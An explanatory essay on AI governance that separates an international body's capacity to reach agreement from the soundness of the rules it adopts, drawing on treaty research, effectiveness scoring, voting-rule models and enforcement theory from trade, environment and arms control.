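# Reaching Agreement and Reaching Good Agreements in AI Governance

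## What separates reaching an agreement from reaching a good one?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards and voluntary pledges through which governments, companies and international organisations try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Internationally, it has to work mostly by agreement, because no authority can order the United States, China and every other country to follow the same rule. An international rule-making body therefore has to get the parties to agree on a text they will keep to, and it has to make sure that the text deals with the problem. Success at one is often mistaken for success at the other. Most AI institutions are too young to show how far the two can diverge, so the clearest cases come from the older fields of trade, finance, the environment and arms control.

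One example is the Mediterranean Action Plan, which sixteen coastal states agreed on in 1975 under the United Nations Environment Programme (Costa, *Environmental Cooperation in the Mediterranean*). They followed it with the Barcelona Convention against pollution of the sea and several protocols, which are side treaties on particular sources of harm. The members included "good friends and bitter enemies" (Los Angeles Times, 1990), so the agreement was a diplomatic achievement. But pollution kept rising, and the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, called the plan "an embarrassing failure". They argued that the negotiators won consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and attached no enforcement mechanism to the minimal targets that remained.

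That verdict is harsher than the evidence supports. It rests on a single magazine article from 1995, and one of the article's examples, the flouting of a European Union ban on long drift nets, concerns a different body's rule. Kütting reports in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* that the 1976 dumping protocol did prohibit ships and aircraft from dumping certain listed substances, and required permits for others. The Plan's UN coordinator told the Los Angeles Times in 1990 that its members had reversed the trend, though he was describing his own programme. Frantzi's view in *What determines the institutional performance of environmental regimes?* is somewhere in between, that the Plan was a success when the states created it but inadequate later.

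A narrower criticism, of the 1980 protocol on pollution from land, is better supported. The protocol lists the substances that members should control, but it sets no emission limits or deadlines, only a provision that members should progressively adopt guidelines. Kütting points out that people who study diplomacy could count the protocol as a success because members cooperated closely and reviewed it regularly, but she finds no environmental benefit in it.

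Capacity to agree is how reliably and quickly a body gets the parties that matter to accept a common text and keep to it. Soundness is how well the agreed rule deals with the problem it addresses, compared with the other rules that were available. A rule is not poor merely because the problem persists, if nothing better was available. Bodies with high capacity and bodies with low capacity have each produced both sound and poor rules.

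- Agreed and sound: since 1978 an international convention has required oil tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and owners have fitted them almost without exception.
- Agreed and poor: whaling states long kept to catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway.
- Sound but not agreed: firm emission limits, with dates, for pollution flowing off the Mediterranean coast.
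- Neither: the Mediterranean protocol on offshore drilling took nearly ten years to negotiate, set no clear standards for running the rigs, and was still unratified when Kütting wrote.

The same governments had first tried a worse rule for oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but by the figures that Downs and colleagues cite, discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. It is hard to observe a tanker rinsing its tanks in mid-ocean, but any port inspector can see that a ballast tank is missing, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the certificate. The near-perfect record shows only that ships fitted the tanks, so the case that the rule was sound also depends on the engineering. Ballast water that never touches the cargo tanks carries no cargo oil overboard.

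### Who makes rules for AI, and how a text passes

No single institution does this work for AI. Governments make some rules together through treaties, universal organisations such as the UN and UNESCO, clubs such as the G7 group of rich democracies, and a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The European Union legislates for its member states. Standards bodies write technical specifications, and companies sign codes and pledges. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) mapped fifteen of these bodies and texts in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, comparing who may join, what they emphasise and how much formal structure they have. They measured formal structure by giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law, got all five. WAICO, an organisation that China proposed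 in 2025, got one because it then had little more than a name, a host city and a purpose. A month after that count, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

These bodies differ in how a text passes. Under consensus, it passes when no party maintains an objection. A delegate who dislikes a clause and keeps quiet has let it through, so consensus need not mean active support. A unanimity rule is stricter: every party must consent, and each therefore holds a veto. Under majority voting a text passes over the objections of the losing side, sometimes with a raised bar such as two thirds. (Which of these helps a group pick the right answer is a separate matter from which helps it finish.)

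A good deal depends on what happens when there is no consensus. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, a panel's ruling in a dispute took effect only if there was a consensus to adopt it, so the losing state could block the ruling against itself. The WTO's founders kept the consensus requirement but reversed the default, as Downs and colleagues describe. Under the WTO procedure, a ruling stands unless there is a consensus to reject it, which the winning state is unlikely to join.

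Treaties lean towards consensus because a state is bound, with few exceptions, only by what it accepts, whereas a majority within a country can legitimately impose a speed limit on people who voted against it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, concludes that governments can therefore ensure their own compliance by setting the standard low enough for everyone to meet, which lawyers call the problem of the slowest boat.

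Texts also differ in legal force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI, which had 21 signatories on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues explain in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* that signing ends the bargaining and expresses a government's consent to the text, while ratification makes the treaty binding on the country. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the European Union ratified in May 2026, and that Canada, Japan and Israel had signed without ratifying. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, to enter into force, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

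Voluntary agreements don't need a vote in parliament. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that sixteen companies signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments this way at the Seoul summit of May 2024. But nobody can take a company to court for breaking such a pledge the way they could for breaking a law. Legal force is still a poor guide to how much a text requires, because a voluntary code can require much more than a binding treaty.

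Participation is how many parties join an agreement, and whether they include those whose conduct matters most. WAICO has 29 founding states, while the Seoul commitments have sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu. For a rule about testing frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, those companies' signatures probably matter more than those of most of the 29 states.

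Depth is how far an agreement makes parties depart from what they would have done without it. This usage comes from Downs and colleagues, who would ideally measure the share of the possible joint benefit that a treaty captures. Because that share is so hard to estimate, they measure the departure from expected behavior instead. A deep agreement can still be unsound. For example, a rule that allowed developers to train their models only at night would be very deep because it would greatly change what they do, but it wouldn't protect anyone.

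### Why compliance does not show quality

Compliance means doing what an agreement's text prescribes, and it is the most natural thing to check once an agreement exists. In the 1990s, a group of scholars was encouraged that states mostly kept their treaties with little threat of punishment, and thought international cooperation might be stronger than pessimists believed. Simmons (1998) cautions in *Compliance with International Agreements* that a badly designed agreement can have high compliance and still leave the pollution, or whatever else it addresses, much as it was. Downs and colleagues explain the reason for caution at greater length, using a story about school orchestras.

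A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and at fifteen in a neighbouring district that cut nothing. Orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, and about the same number, so she concludes that the rehearsals were a waste of money. But she hasn't considered how difficult the music was. Orchestras that rehearse less can avoid mistakes by choosing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky, and counting wrong notes won't show that.

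Data on treaty compliance have a selection problem. States seldom spend years negotiating a text that they expect to break, so the treaties that exist tend to contain promises that the parties find easy to keep. The compliance rate for these treaties is therefore weak evidence of how the same states would behave under a demanding rule.

The whaling quotas are the clearest case of high compliance with an undemanding agreement. Raustiala describes compliance with them as nearly perfect because the negotiators had written down what the whalers were already doing, though evidence has since emerged that the Soviet Union falsified its catch figures. SALT II, the 1979 arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required real cuts in missile launchers and bombers. But Downs and colleagues estimate that it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent,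 close to what both sides had planned. After 1991, the former Soviet states came into full compliance with many environmental treaties by accident, because their industry had collapsed.

Low compliance can also mislead, because a rule that is often broken may still change behavior. Los Angeles has violated American clean air standards for decades, but Raustiala notes that its days over the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Similarly, most drivers exceed the speed limit but still drive more slowly than they would without it. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the opening months. Many of these drivers came from other states, perhaps to enjoy driving fast, so the increase overstates how much the limit had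 slowed Montanans.

Suppose ten AI developers that already publish safety policies sign a pledge to publish them. Compliance is immediately 100 percent, but nothing has changed. Some parties that keep an easy promise would also have kept a hard one, so high compliance is not necessarily a bad sign. But the compliance rate can't distinguish those parties from the ones that would have broken a hard promise. That requires an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement.

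### Putting a number on it

The Oslo-Potsdam effectiveness score builds that estimate in. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, describe it as the improvement that an agreement achieved, divided by the improvement that was possible:

effectiveness score = (actual result − no-agreement result) ÷ (best attainable result − no-agreement result)

A score of 0 means that the agreement made no difference, and 1 means that it did as well as possible. Suppose there would be 100 AI incidents a year without a rule, 80 with the rule the parties agreed on, and 20 with the best attainable rule. The rule prevents 20 of the 80 incidents that could have been prevented, so it scores 20/80, or 0.25. The formula doesn't include compliance, so the score can be 0.25 even when every party complies fully, in which case the other three quarters of the possible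 benefit was lost because of how the parties wrote the rule.

Only one of the three numbers can be observed. The no-agreement result has to be estimated, and the score changes with the estimate. If it was 90 rather than 100, the score drops to 10/70, about 0.14. If incidents would have fallen to 80 anyway, because developers were improving their products for commercial reasons, the score is zero. Hovi and colleagues list several ways to make the estimate: expert panels that reason through the counterfactual, simulation, cost-benefit models of what each country would do alone, the situation before the agreement, and statistical separation of the agreement's effect from other causes. The "before" figure is the easiest to get, but it is misleading whenever the problem was already growing or shrinking by itself.

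Oran Young, a leading scholar of international environmental agreements, criticized the score on these and other grounds. He argued that experts' guesses about a world without the agreement are fragile, and that a score that tracks one problem can miss side effects, so an agreement might score high while doing more harm than good overall. Hovi and colleagues concede a fair amount of this. Their best reply is that a comparison between scores can hold up even when the scores themselves are wrong. In the invented example, suppose the parties tighten their rule and incidents fall from 80 to 60. With a no-agreement figure of 100, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and with a figure of 90, it rises from 0.14 to 0.43. Analysts who disagree about the level of the score can therefore still agree that the change was an improvement. In *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, Young (2003) found much to recommend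 in the approach as a concept, but thought the revised version still left the fundamental problems with both estimates unsolved.

The reply is weaker for AI than for air pollution. It works when the error in the no-agreement figure is about the same at both dates, but AI technology may have changed a great deal between measurements. Even the observable number is unreliable. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026), an opinion article, points out that AI incidents are reported inconsistently, if at all. A precise score for an AI agreement would therefore be mostly invented at present. The formula is still useful as a reminder that anyone who calls an agreement a success is assuming something about the other two numbers.

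### Good for whom, and by whose estimate of risk?

A deeper objection to the best attainable result is that "best" depends on what one wants. Hovi and colleagues accept Young's description of it as an "essentially contested concept". It could mean the largest net economic gain, the best politically feasible outcome, or, for a fishery, the largest catch the stock can sustain.

In AI governance, the parties openly disagree about aims. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen bodies and texts by subtracting each one's emphasis on rights and safety from its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness. The EU AI Act scores −2.0, the Council of Europe treaty −1.5, and WAICO, which they read from its founding statements, +2.0. Bodies that admit members by shared values lean towards rights and safety, while bodies open to every state put more weight on development. If a rule kept the most capable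 models out of most countries, one camp could consider it an excellent barrier to misuse, and the other could object that it denies people technology they need.

In the invented example, one government holds that the best rule would leave 20 incidents a year. Another thinks that any rule strict enough to get below 70 would deprive its hospitals and schools of useful tools, so it considers 70 the best attainable result. The same agreement, with the same 80 incidents, scores 0.25 for the first government and 20/30, or about 0.67, for the second, though neither has made a factual mistake. Different estimates of risk can also make scores differ, because people who expect rare catastrophes will not take much comfort from a count of ordinary incidents.

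Agreement also has drawbacks, which affect some parties more than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) weighs the benefits of coordination, such as fewer firms moving to wherever the rules are laxest, against its drawbacks: less national sovereignty, less room to experiment with different regulations, and long negotiations between countries that want different things. Having no common rule will therefore sometimes be the right option.

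Whether an agreement is sound therefore depends on a stated aim and a stated estimate of risk. That does not make soundness a matter of taste, because once someone has named the aim, whether a rule serves it better than the alternatives is a factual question. Some rules also fail under nearly any aim. People who disagree about safety and development can agree that a text that changes nobody's conduct advances neither, though it may still serve signatories who only wanted to be seen signing.

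### A scorecard

Since we can't get a single reliable number, it makes more sense to ask separate questions about an agreement, three about the capacity to agree and four about soundness. The right-hand column lists the answers for the Mediterranean Plan, based mostly on evidence from Kütting.

| Test | Question | Mediterranean Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: who joined | Do the members include those whose conduct matters most? | Sixteen coastal states in 1975, rivals among them |
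| Agreement: how fast | How long does it take to reach a text, and then to bring it into force? | First two protocols in 1976; nearly ten years of talks on offshore drilling |
| Agreement: how durable | Do members stay, and keep to the text under strain? | Members stayed, and amended the Convention in 1995 |
| Soundness: depth | How far do members depart from what they would have done anyway? | Some restriction on dumping from ships; no emission limits for pollution from land |
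| Soundness: fit to the risk | Does the rule reach the main sources of harm? | The first protocols left out routine oil discharges, though oil was the main worry |
| Soundness: means of checking | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Regular reviews, with no emission limits to check against |
| Soundness: ease of correction | Can members repair the rule when they learn more? | Reviews of the land-based protocol led to no tightening, on Kütting's account |

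We deliberately left out a total score. Wide membership cannot make up for a rule that fails to address the hazard, and an average would hide that failure.

The first row is the easiest to fill in, which is probably why published measures favour it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of countries, has an indicator called "depth of participation". A country earns credit for belonging to a specialist AI body, signing a joint statement or hosting a summit. Joint evaluations of AI systems also count and are more substantive, but most of the list measures attendance. Although there are many forums, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant efforts.

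Verification could arguably go in either half of the table. It belongs under soundness because a rule that nobody can check may be ignored in practice, as the tanker discharge limits were. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states might cooperate only if they can verify one another's compliance, since a party that follows the rule alone may put itself at a disadvantage and do little to reduce the risk. Better ways to inspect data centres might therefore make possible an agreement that diplomacy alone could not achieve.

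When an agreement is new, the test people most often leave out is how easily it can be corrected. Governments set discharge limits for tankers in 1954 and did not switch to equipment rules until 1978. For 24 years they kept a rule that ships were breaking many times over, and the physics of the problem hardly changed in that time. AI changes faster, so a rule written for this year's models may need repair well before governments have finished ratifying it.

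## Does winning more signatures make an agreement weaker?

When a rule needs the consent of every party, the most reluctant party decides how strict it can be. Arild Underdal, a political scientist who also helped devise the effectiveness score, set out this idea, known as the law of the least ambitious program, in a 1980 book on north-east Atlantic fisheries. Hovi and Sprinz list its assumptions in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*: every significant party has to agree, governments care only about the consequences for themselves, and they judge a proposal on its own merits rather than as part of a wider bargain. Under these assumptions, collective action can go no further than "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

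Underdal did not think this was unavoidable, because arguments, payments or pressure sometimes move a reluctant government. In 1998 he added that only pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without, really have a veto. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, came into force even though the United States repudiated it.

Suppose five states are negotiating a single rule on how thoroughly developers must test AI models. Strictness runs from 0, the current situation of no rule, to 100. The states' ideal levels are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and each accepts any rule closer to its ideal than 0 is. The state with an ideal of 10 would accept 19, because 19 is nine points from its ideal and 0 is ten points away. It is indifferent between 20 and no rule, and it refuses anything above 20. Unanimity therefore allows at most 20, although the other four states all want 30 or more.

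A binding majority vote gives 50, because three of the five states prefer 50 to anything lower and three prefer it to anything higher. The three keenest states could instead form a club without the other two. They could agree on 50, which is what the least keen of them wants, and perhaps on something stricter.

The arrangement that protects people best depends on where developers build frontier models. The last two columns below show the strictness of the rule multiplied by the share of frontier development it covers.

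| Arrangement | Strictness | Protection if all five states build equally | Protection if only the two least keen states build |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, by unanimity | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All five, by binding majority vote | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Club of the three keenest | 50 | 30 | 0 |

If all five states build equally, the club does better than the unanimous treaty despite having two fewer members, which is the usual argument for starting small with committed states. But if the two outsiders do all the building, the club's strict rule covers none of it. Those two could match the protection of the five-state treaty by signing a rule of 20 between themselves. AI is probably closer to the second case, since most frontier developers are in the United States and China, though neither country is reluctant on every question.

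The majority vote looks best in both columns only because it is binding in the example. A sovereign state can usually walk away. The state that wants 10 would leave because it prefers no rule to a rule of 50, while the state that wants 30 would stay because it accepts anything up to 60. If the two least keen states split AI development equally between them, protection falls from 50 to 25. That is still above 20, but it is an average of one developer country under a strict rule and one under no rule, so it offers little reassurance if a single careless developer can do the damage.

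### When a veto protects a strict rule

Hovi and Sprinz think people apply Underdal's law too widely, and they give four reasons. The simplest is that some bodies decide by majority vote. The EU's Council of Ministers decides most matters by a weighted majority, and the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species can amend its lists by a two-thirds vote. EU talks on catalytic converters required unanimity and stalled in the late 1980s over small cars. An ambitious standard became possible once the rule changed to majority voting.

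This exception is less common in practice than in the formal rules, because governments that could outvote one another often don't. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz reproduce, unanimity or consensus was the formal decision rule in 47 percent of cases but the actual practice in 79 percent.

Their second reason is that if a new agreement fails, an old one may stay in force. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Once the sanctions were in force, lifting them required nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could keep them in place.

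Third, the least ambitious proposal may be less ambitious than the status quo. In 1996 and 1997 Britain led an attempt to curb the powers of the European Court of Justice, but it failed because it needed every member's consent.

The remaining reason is the order of voting. Suppose the five states will vote on a rule of 10 and a rule of 18, and will fall back to 0 if both fail. If the rule of 10 comes up first, a keen state can safely veto it, because the least keen state will then accept 18 rather than nothing. If 18 comes up first, the least keen state can veto it and wait for 10. The order can therefore make the result nearly twice as strict. But it can't get the group past 20, so the order limits what the law can predict more than it lets the group escape the veto.

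For AI, the second and third reasons will matter mostly after a first treaty exists. Until then, failing to agree means having no international rule, which gives the reluctant states the advantage. Once a rule of 20 is in force, the reluctant states cannot lower it to 10 without the keen states' consent, though they can leave. The same veto would also protect a badly designed rule, which is a reason to care about the quality of the first text as well as its strictness.

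A veto also works only if the government holding it can withstand pressure from the others. In the 1980s, an EU directive on large power plants and other combustion plants again required unanimity, and Britain was the least ambitious party. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it then gave way.

### Deep promises need enforcement

Even if negotiators agree on a strict text, the parties still have to keep to it. Downs and colleagues, who warned against judging treaties by compliance, also built a tariff model that shows why deeper promises are harder to keep.

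Two states each charge tariffs of 100 percent on the other's goods when there is no treaty. Both gain if they cut their tariffs equally. But each government gains even more, for a while, if the other side cuts and it does not, because its exporters sell more abroad and its protected industries stay protected. No court can force either of them to comply. The only deterrent is that if one cheats, both go back to 100 percent for a set number of periods. The treaty holds as long as

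gain from cheating for one period ≤ present value of the treaty benefits lost during the punishment

The discount factor measures how much a benefit in the next period is worth today. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. A cheater who loses the treaty's benefits for the next two periods therefore loses 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85, times the benefit of one period. In their model, two periods of punishment are enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but one period is not.

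Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the model, the gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut, while the benefit at first rises roughly in proportion to it. Doubling a small cut therefore quadruples the gain from cheating but only about doubles the benefit that a cheater would lose in each period.

The two sides could make the punishment longer, but punishment counts for less the further away it is. Even if cooperation ends forever, the total loss is 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 19 periods' worth, which is about ten times the loss from the two-period punishment. That threat can support a cut of at most 37.19 percent, which leaves tariffs at about 63 percent. A more ambitious treaty would collapse, even if both sides would have been better off under it.

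The exact figures depend on the equations that Downs and colleagues chose, so there is no reason to expect the 37 percent figure to apply to an AI treaty. But the pattern carries over to any agreement in which each side does best by cheating while the other complies. A limit on the size of training runs might be a harder case than tariffs, because a state that cheated for a year could gain a technical lead and keep it after the others stopped complying. Returning to business as usual would then do little to punish that state.

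Other promises need no enforcement because a state gains nothing by departing from the common procedure. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) gives the examples of rules for bank transfers between countries, emergencies at sea and notification of nuclear accidents. A shared format for reporting AI incidents would probably need no enforcement either.

The history of arms control partly supports the model. Downs and colleagues report that scholars regard the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. It limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones weighed closer to 36,000. Japan cheated systematically, and the United States failed to detect most of it. But treaties from the end of the Cold War eliminated whole classes of missiles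 in Europe and cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that these agreements were deep but doubt that they were as deep as they look, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have disarmed anyway.

Downs later reported a broader test that he had carried out with two colleagues. They read the texts of fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed, looking for enforcement provisions. Thirty-five had none or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, fine or other means of enforcement. The researchers also scored each agreement for depth, based on how far behavior had changed since governments signed it. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means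 a perfect positive one.

That relation is strong, but Downs calls the measure of depth crude, and it does not account for changes that would have happened anyway. Because it counts changes that actually took place, it also cannot show whether states add enforcement when they plan to do something difficult or whether enforcement makes them do it. Either would be a good reason to want enforcement in a demanding AI treaty.

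In data on more than 200 global environmental treaties, countries were less likely to join treaties with specific obligations, such as numerical targets, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement did not seem to deter them. Offers of assistance raised participation substantially, and procedures for settling disputes tended to raise it too. There is therefore some trade-off between depth and membership, since specific obligations are often what makes a treaty deep. Enforcement may deter countries more than it appears to in these data, because negotiators probably leave out sanctions when they expect important countries to balk at them.

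Treaties without enforcement have a poor record in several fields. Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and combined the 82 better ones in a statistical analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In other fields, including the environment, human rights and security, enforcement was the only feature under negotiators' control that showed potential to make treaties work better. These results are averages over very different treaties, and treaties with enforcement may differ from the rest in other ways. They are still a reason to doubt that the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which belongs to the human rights tradition, will achieve much.

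### Why governments sign treaties that are easy to break

Only ten of the fifty environmental agreements clearly had enforcement, which is odd if enforcement helps and does not obviously reduce the number of signatures. Elections may be the reason. Battaglini and Harstad (2016) argue in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* that governments facing re-election prefer weak treaties, whether or not they care about the environment. They call a treaty strong if whichever party wins the next election will comply with it, and weak if one of the parties would break it.

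In an invented example, a green party rates the burden of complying with a treaty at 2, the median voter (whose vote decides the election) rates it at 5, and a brown party rates it at 8. The government that negotiates the treaty also chooses the sanction for breaking it.

With a sanction of 9, both parties would comply. This treaty is strong, but it gives the voter no reason to prefer either party, so the government gets no electoral advantage. A green government does better with a sanction of 6. The voter would then rather comply, at a cost of 5, than pay 6, but the brown party would rather pay 6 than bear a cost of 8, so the treaty gives the voter a reason to re-elect the greens. A brown government would choose a sanction of 4. The voter would then rather pay 4 than bear a cost of 5, but the green party would still comply, so only the brown party would do as the voter wishes.

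Both governments have signed a treaty that the brown party would break. In a version of the model where the size of the promise can vary, weak treaties also contain larger promises than strong ones would, because the negotiators know there is a fair chance that compliance will be only partial. An ambitious target is therefore little evidence that a treaty is serious.

Battaglini and Harstad see this behavior in the Kyoto negotiations. The American delegation was aiming to return emissions to their 1990 levels because it expected resistance in the Senate. Then Vice President Al Gore, who was planning to run for president, took charge and accepted a cut of 7 percent below 1990, which was unlikely to be ratified unless the Democrats did well in the next elections. George W. Bush won the presidency and abandoned the plan to ratify. In Canada, a Liberal government ratified a target of 6 percent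 below 1990, and the next, Conservative government abandoned it.

These stories fit the theory well, perhaps because they helped to motivate it. The statistical evidence is more mixed. Across 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties, democracies were more likely to sign within five years of a treaty's opening, as the theory predicts. The theory also makes a more distinctive prediction, that treaties do less good when democracies sign them, but simple comparisons of carbon dioxide emissions showed the opposite. The predicted pattern appeared only after Battaglini and Harstad allowed for fixed differences between countries, such as the quality of their courts. That adjustment is reasonable, but the finding isn't firm, because its sign depends on the method.

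Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, offer a theory in which elections push governments the other way. A government in office would rather spend money now and have its successors protect the environment, but its successors will have the same preference once in office. By joining a treaty that takes effect later, today's government can commit them to protecting the environment.

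This could explain why countries join agreements even when joining doesn't change how other countries behave. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands came into force in 1975 with 23 members and now has 172. Each new member has to list at least one wetland on its own territory, but existing members don't have to protect any more of theirs. A country that joins may be trying to restrain its own future governments. This motive should be strongest when much of the benefit stays within the country, as it might with a rule that protects its citizens from badly tested AI products.

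Both theories can be right, because a government might want to bind its successor on one issue and campaign on the difference between the parties on another. A practical check for an AI treaty is whether the main opposition party would comply with it. If it wouldn't, the signature is useful only until the government changes.

### When broad and shallow beats narrow and deep

Some models support shallow treaties, though these have mostly looked like failures so far. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, shows that countries will often do better with a treaty designed to keep everyone in than with a more demanding one that only some join. In his consensus treaty, the parties choose the level of effort that is best for all of them together, on condition that every country takes part. To get this result, he has to weaken the usual assumption about how rational countries are. Harstad and Kessler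 reach a similar conclusion with a model in which governments put off costly policies. In their model, there is always some broad, shallow agreement that leaves every country better off than a narrow, deep one.

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, makes it possible to see when this advantage appears and when it runs out. In his model, identical countries decide whether to join a climate treaty, and the members then decide how much to contribute. A weight between 0 and 1 describes how far each member takes the others' benefits into account. A weight of 1 gives a deep treaty, in which each counts the others' benefits as fully as its own, and a lower weight gives a more modest one. With his other constants set to 1, two formulas describe the result:

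contribution of each member = weight × (number of members − 1)

largest number of members that will stay = 1 + 2 ÷ weight

The second formula reflects the temptation to stay outside a treaty and benefit from what its members do. A deep treaty requires so much of each member that only three will stay, while a modest treaty can keep many more.

| Weight on others' benefits | Countries that matter | Members | Contribution of each | Total |
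|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (deep) | 21 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 (modest) | 21 | 21 | 2 | 42 |
| 1 (deep) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 (modest) | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 (in between) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

With 21 countries, the modest treaty achieves seven times as much as the deep one, though each member contributes the same amount in both. Members of the modest treaty give less weight to one another, but more members benefit, and the two effects cancel out. Harstad uses this reasoning to explain the move from the Kyoto Protocol, under which 37 countries had binding commitments, to the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which 195 signatories set their own targets. The economist Jean Tirole, whom he quotes, thinks voluntary targets are an inadequate response to climate change. The model is consistent with his view, since it only compares one imperfect treaty with another.

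With only five countries, the very modest treaty does worse than the deep one, because every country that matters joins but the treaty requires too little of them. The best treaty is the one in between, which requires as much as possible without driving any country out. Harstad concludes that a shallow agreement is better when there are many potential members and few would join a deep one. Few countries have companies that build frontier models, so an AI treaty about those models would soon run out of useful countries to recruit. A rule about how governments use AI is different, because nearly 200 of them could usefully join.

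### Do all members have to promise the same?

Most of these comparisons assume that one level of ambition applies to everyone. Gilligan argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that this assumption creates the trade-off. If a treaty can set a different level for each member, a keen state has no reason to do less because a reluctant one has joined.

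He proves it in a model of bargaining over pollution. One state proposes a list of members and a pollution level for each. If all the invited states accept, the treaty takes effect; otherwise, bargaining goes to another round. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four cuts the total to 3.465, and including the fifth cuts it to 2.182.

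The fifth state makes the smallest proportional cut, from 2 to 1.34. But the others value that cut, and to get it, three of them reduce their emissions to 0.11 each, instead of the 0.33 they would emit in the smaller treaty. The state that makes the proposal emits slightly more than before, but not enough to cancel the gain. Adding a reluctant member therefore leads most of the others to promise deeper cuts.

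Some of the large agreements of the last century fit this account. The founders of the GATT did not exclude protectionist countries such as India, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer set different emissions levels for different countries. By contrast, a single currency requires one monetary policy, and European governments argued at length over whether a committed core of countries should go first.

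The proof has a serious limitation, which Gilligan acknowledges. The fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any itself. It signs only because the model requires every invited state to accept before any of them makes cuts. Real treaties usually come into force once enough countries have ratified them, so a reluctant state can wait for the others to go ahead.

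His argument also helps less with AI, because the states that want strict rules may not build frontier models. In the earlier example of five states, suppose the three keen states adopt a rule of 50 and the two reluctant ones sign at 20. If all five build frontier models equally, average protection rises to 38, better than under either the unanimous treaty or the club. If only the two reluctant states build them, it stays at 20. The fifth state in Gilligan's model agreed to cut its pollution because the others made deeper cuts in return. States that build no frontier models have no such cuts to offer, so they would have to offer the builders something else, such as money or access to their markets.

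## What makes a body good at choosing sound rules?

Getting reluctant states to accept a strict rule does little good if the rule is wrong, as the old discharge limits for oil tankers were. Choosing the right rule takes good judgment, and the conditions that support good judgment are mostly different from those that get states to sign.

### How voting rules affect judgment

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group judges better than its members do. Suppose five experts vote on whether a new AI model is dangerous enough to block its release. Each is right 60 percent of the time, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The chance that at least three of them are right is

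10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

where the terms cover exactly three, four and five correct votes. A majority vote is therefore right about 68 percent of the time. With 11 experts the figure is 75 percent, with 41 it is about 90 percent, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

Now suppose the model is dangerous, and all five experts must agree to block it. They will block it only 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, of the time. But if the model is safe, they will wrongly block it only 1 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under majority voting. So requiring unanimity could suit a group that would much rather release a dangerous model than block a safe one.

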